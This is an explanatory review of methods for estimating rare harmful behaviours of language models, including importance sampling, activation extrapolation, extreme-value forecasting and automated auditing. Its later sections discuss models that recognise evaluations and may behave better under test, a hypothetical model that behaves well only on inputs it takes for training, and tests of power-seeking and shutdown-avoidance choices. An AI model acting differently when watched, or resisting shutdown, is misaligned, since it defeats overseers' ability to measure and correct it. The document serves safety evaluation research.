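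Angell and colleagues used *activation steering* to estimate the probability for each request with fewer samples. They recorded the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. The steered model complies far more often. They then applied importance sampling, weighting each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the steered model's.

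This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at that level, because the reference value for each of these requests came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain about one harmful answer. DeepMind used weaker agents only to choose starting conditions and then ran the real agent. Here the less safe model writes the answers itself, so the estimate will usually miss the original model's kinds of harmful answer if the less safe model doesn't produce them.

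Long outputs make the weights unstable. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so a consistent difference of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. One remedy from Angell and colleagues is to switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that all later ratios are 1. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely, penalizing it for departing too far from the original at each step. For the simplest of their events, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random testing, even counting the computation used to train the copy. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Their larger model has 2.6 billion parameters,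 and the method has not yet been tested on an agent working through a long task with tools.

All of this requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies does not.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reduced the problem to a single token. They took small language models with one, two and four layers and asked how often a random input x makes a chosen token t the model's top prediction:

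$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[M(x)=t].$$

The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random Spanish tokens, in which each position is independent of the others. The models always output their top-scoring token, so the input alone determines the outcome. Wu and Hilton selected output tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They had measured these probabilities by running the models on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, though the rarest tokens occurred only about four times each. Each estimation method had a budget of about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs, too few for random testing to find most of these tokens even once.

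Two of their methods use importance sampling. Both favour inputs that raise the token's *logit*, the score from which the model picks its output. The simpler version changes the token probabilities at each position separately, according to each token's average effect on the logit. The other samples whole inputs from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp\!\big(M_t(x)/T\big),$$

where p is the original distribution and $M_t(x)$ the logit of t. T controls how strongly the sampling favours high logits. The sampler replaces one token at a time, using the gradient of the logit to propose promising replacements, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

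Both methods fail if the search never finds an input that produces t. *Activation extrapolation* avoids the search. In the main version, Wu and Hilton ran n random inputs and recorded the activations just before the model computes its logits. They split each set of activations into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b, then combined every a with every b:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\}.$$

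S is the set of activations from which the model would output t. Suppose t appears only when both parts, a and b, are extreme, and each is independently extreme once in 10,000 inputs. Random testing then needs about 100 million inputs to see t once. But 10,000 inputs contain on average one extreme a and one extreme b, and the formula combines them even if they came from different inputs.

The formula is accurate only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose a split that makes the parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. When they gave the method many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling. This suggests that the remaining error comes from the independence assumption rather than a shortage of data.

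They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
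| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The best result for the four-layer model was 1.48, the same score an estimator would get if its estimates were always about 11 times too high or always about four times too low. Wu and Hilton also rescaled every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, partly because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that someone evaluating a new model would not have those probabilities.

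Parulekar and Liu found that, without the rescaling, the importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens, while recombined activations gave estimates that were too high. Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Its graded score is the gap between the logit of t and the highest other logit, so it can move gradually towards activations that produce t. This method was generally more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised heavily, recombining activations scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer a method that errs towards overestimates.

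Wu and Hilton use a hypothetical model to explain why they remain interested in activation methods. The model outputs a cryptographic hash, which is a deliberately scrambled summary of its input. No feasible search could find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that hash. None of the adversaries in the earlier sections could find a failure with an equally obscure trigger. However, the experiments concern single tokens from tiny models, and Wu and Hilton say that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or action in the world.

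### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind's 2018 work on driving as a precursor. It measures the *elicitation probability* of each query in a small test set, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolates to the worst queries in a larger set without searching for them. This is the same quantity as $f_*(x)$ for a starting pose. A query that has never produced a failure can still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so the probability is more informative than a list of passes.

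They convert each elicitation probability p into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly in a straight line. If one query in n scores at least ψ, then

$$\ln(1/n)=a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and use the fit to estimate the score for a larger n.

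Suppose a test set contains 1,000 queries. The most dangerous query has an elicitation probability of 1%, the tenth most dangerous has 0.1%, and the eight between them lie on the line. The fit gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For n = 100,000, the left side of the equation is −11.51, so ψ ≈ −0.72 and the elicitation probability is about 13%. In this example, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

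| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% | forecast |

If the other 990 queries never fail, a test that samples one answer per query has a 97% chance of finding no failures. The same line predicts about five failures in a deployment of 100,000 queries. Multiplying the test set's risk by 100 gives only about three, because that leaves out deployment queries more dangerous than any in the test.

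The forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the most dangerous query had an elicitation probability of 2% and the other nine stayed the same, refitting the line would nearly double the forecast for 100,000 queries, to about 25%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models and 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method, which fits a line through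 the top ten scores.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could compute in a single pass, but a model can give the same information in many other words. The forecasts stayed accurate when the researchers sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword, but that experiment was much smaller. Angell and colleagues' estimator could supply more realistic elicitation probabilities, and they used such estimates to predict harm on queries outside the test set. They also found that harmless rewording can change a query's elicitation probability by orders of magnitude, so an evaluator who tests one version of a request learns little about close variants.

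In the experiment closest to testing agents, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the test set had raised the probability of the unwanted choice above 50%, their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

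Their forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over that range. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if users change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

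### Searching without estimating a rate

Automated auditing tools generate many situations and check whether the model misbehaves in them. Many of these tools resemble the maze search more than the risk estimator. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model fail, skews the tests towards those prompts, so the results no longer show how common failures are. They describe one tool, Bloom (2025), that does measure how often and how severely a chosen behaviour appears. But Bloom generates its own test scenarios, so the frequency it measures may differ from the frequency in actual use.

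Jones and colleagues add that a search can find behaviours too rare to matter and still miss others because it varied the wrong part of the input. The search is still worth running, because nobody can estimate the rate of a behaviour that nobody has thought of. According to AlgeriaTech, OpenAI found a previously unknown misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, which it named "calculator hacking", by examining simulated conversations. Once an audit has found such a behaviour, an evaluator can define it precisely and estimate its rate on realistic conversations. Wu and Hilton note that a red-teaming method can also be used for importance sampling if the evaluator can compute the required weights.

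### When the model can tell that it is being tested

The humanoid's inputs don't distinguish a test from any other episode, but the text a language model reads often reveals that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to notice this *evaluation awareness*. This ability undermines the remaining assumption of the 2018 methods, that an agent which fails with probability $f_*(x)$ in a test fails with the same probability in use.

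In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers measured how often models thought they were being tested. The rate was about the same in simulated conversations as in real use, but differed in traditional evaluations. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 identified existing evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, the estimated failure rate can be far too low. Suppose that a model fails once in 1,000 runs in use, never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as usual. If it recognises 99.72% of tests, it will fail about once in 357,000 test runs. More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of this lower rate. Importance sampling can't correct the error either, because its weights adjust for how often each situation occurs, not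 how the model behaves in it.

Conversely, an agent that mistakes a real target for part of an exercise may attack it when it would otherwise have held back. According to AISI's technical paper, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. The 8% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for the same tasks outside a test.

Searching for dangerous inputs may make tests easier for the model to recognise, since an input chosen for being extreme, or assembled from unrelated tokens, seldom looks like an ordinary request. Starting from recorded conversations reduces this problem, but tool use makes this approach harder. If the model being tested issues a command that does not appear in the recording, the simulation has to invent a result, and an implausible one may reveal the test to the model.

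Wu and Hilton consider the extreme case of a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as training inputs. They suggest estimating its failure probability over a distribution wide enough to give every input it might receive in use some small probability. Building such a distribution for an agent with tools would be very hard, and the failure probabilities could be far smaller than any their methods have estimated.

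OpenAI can repeat its measurements on real traffic after release and compare them with the forecasts. This can show whether a behaviour differs between tests and real use if it is common enough to measure in both. To make the same comparison for a failure that occurs once in a million runs, the developer would have to review millions of real runs, and the failures would already have happened.
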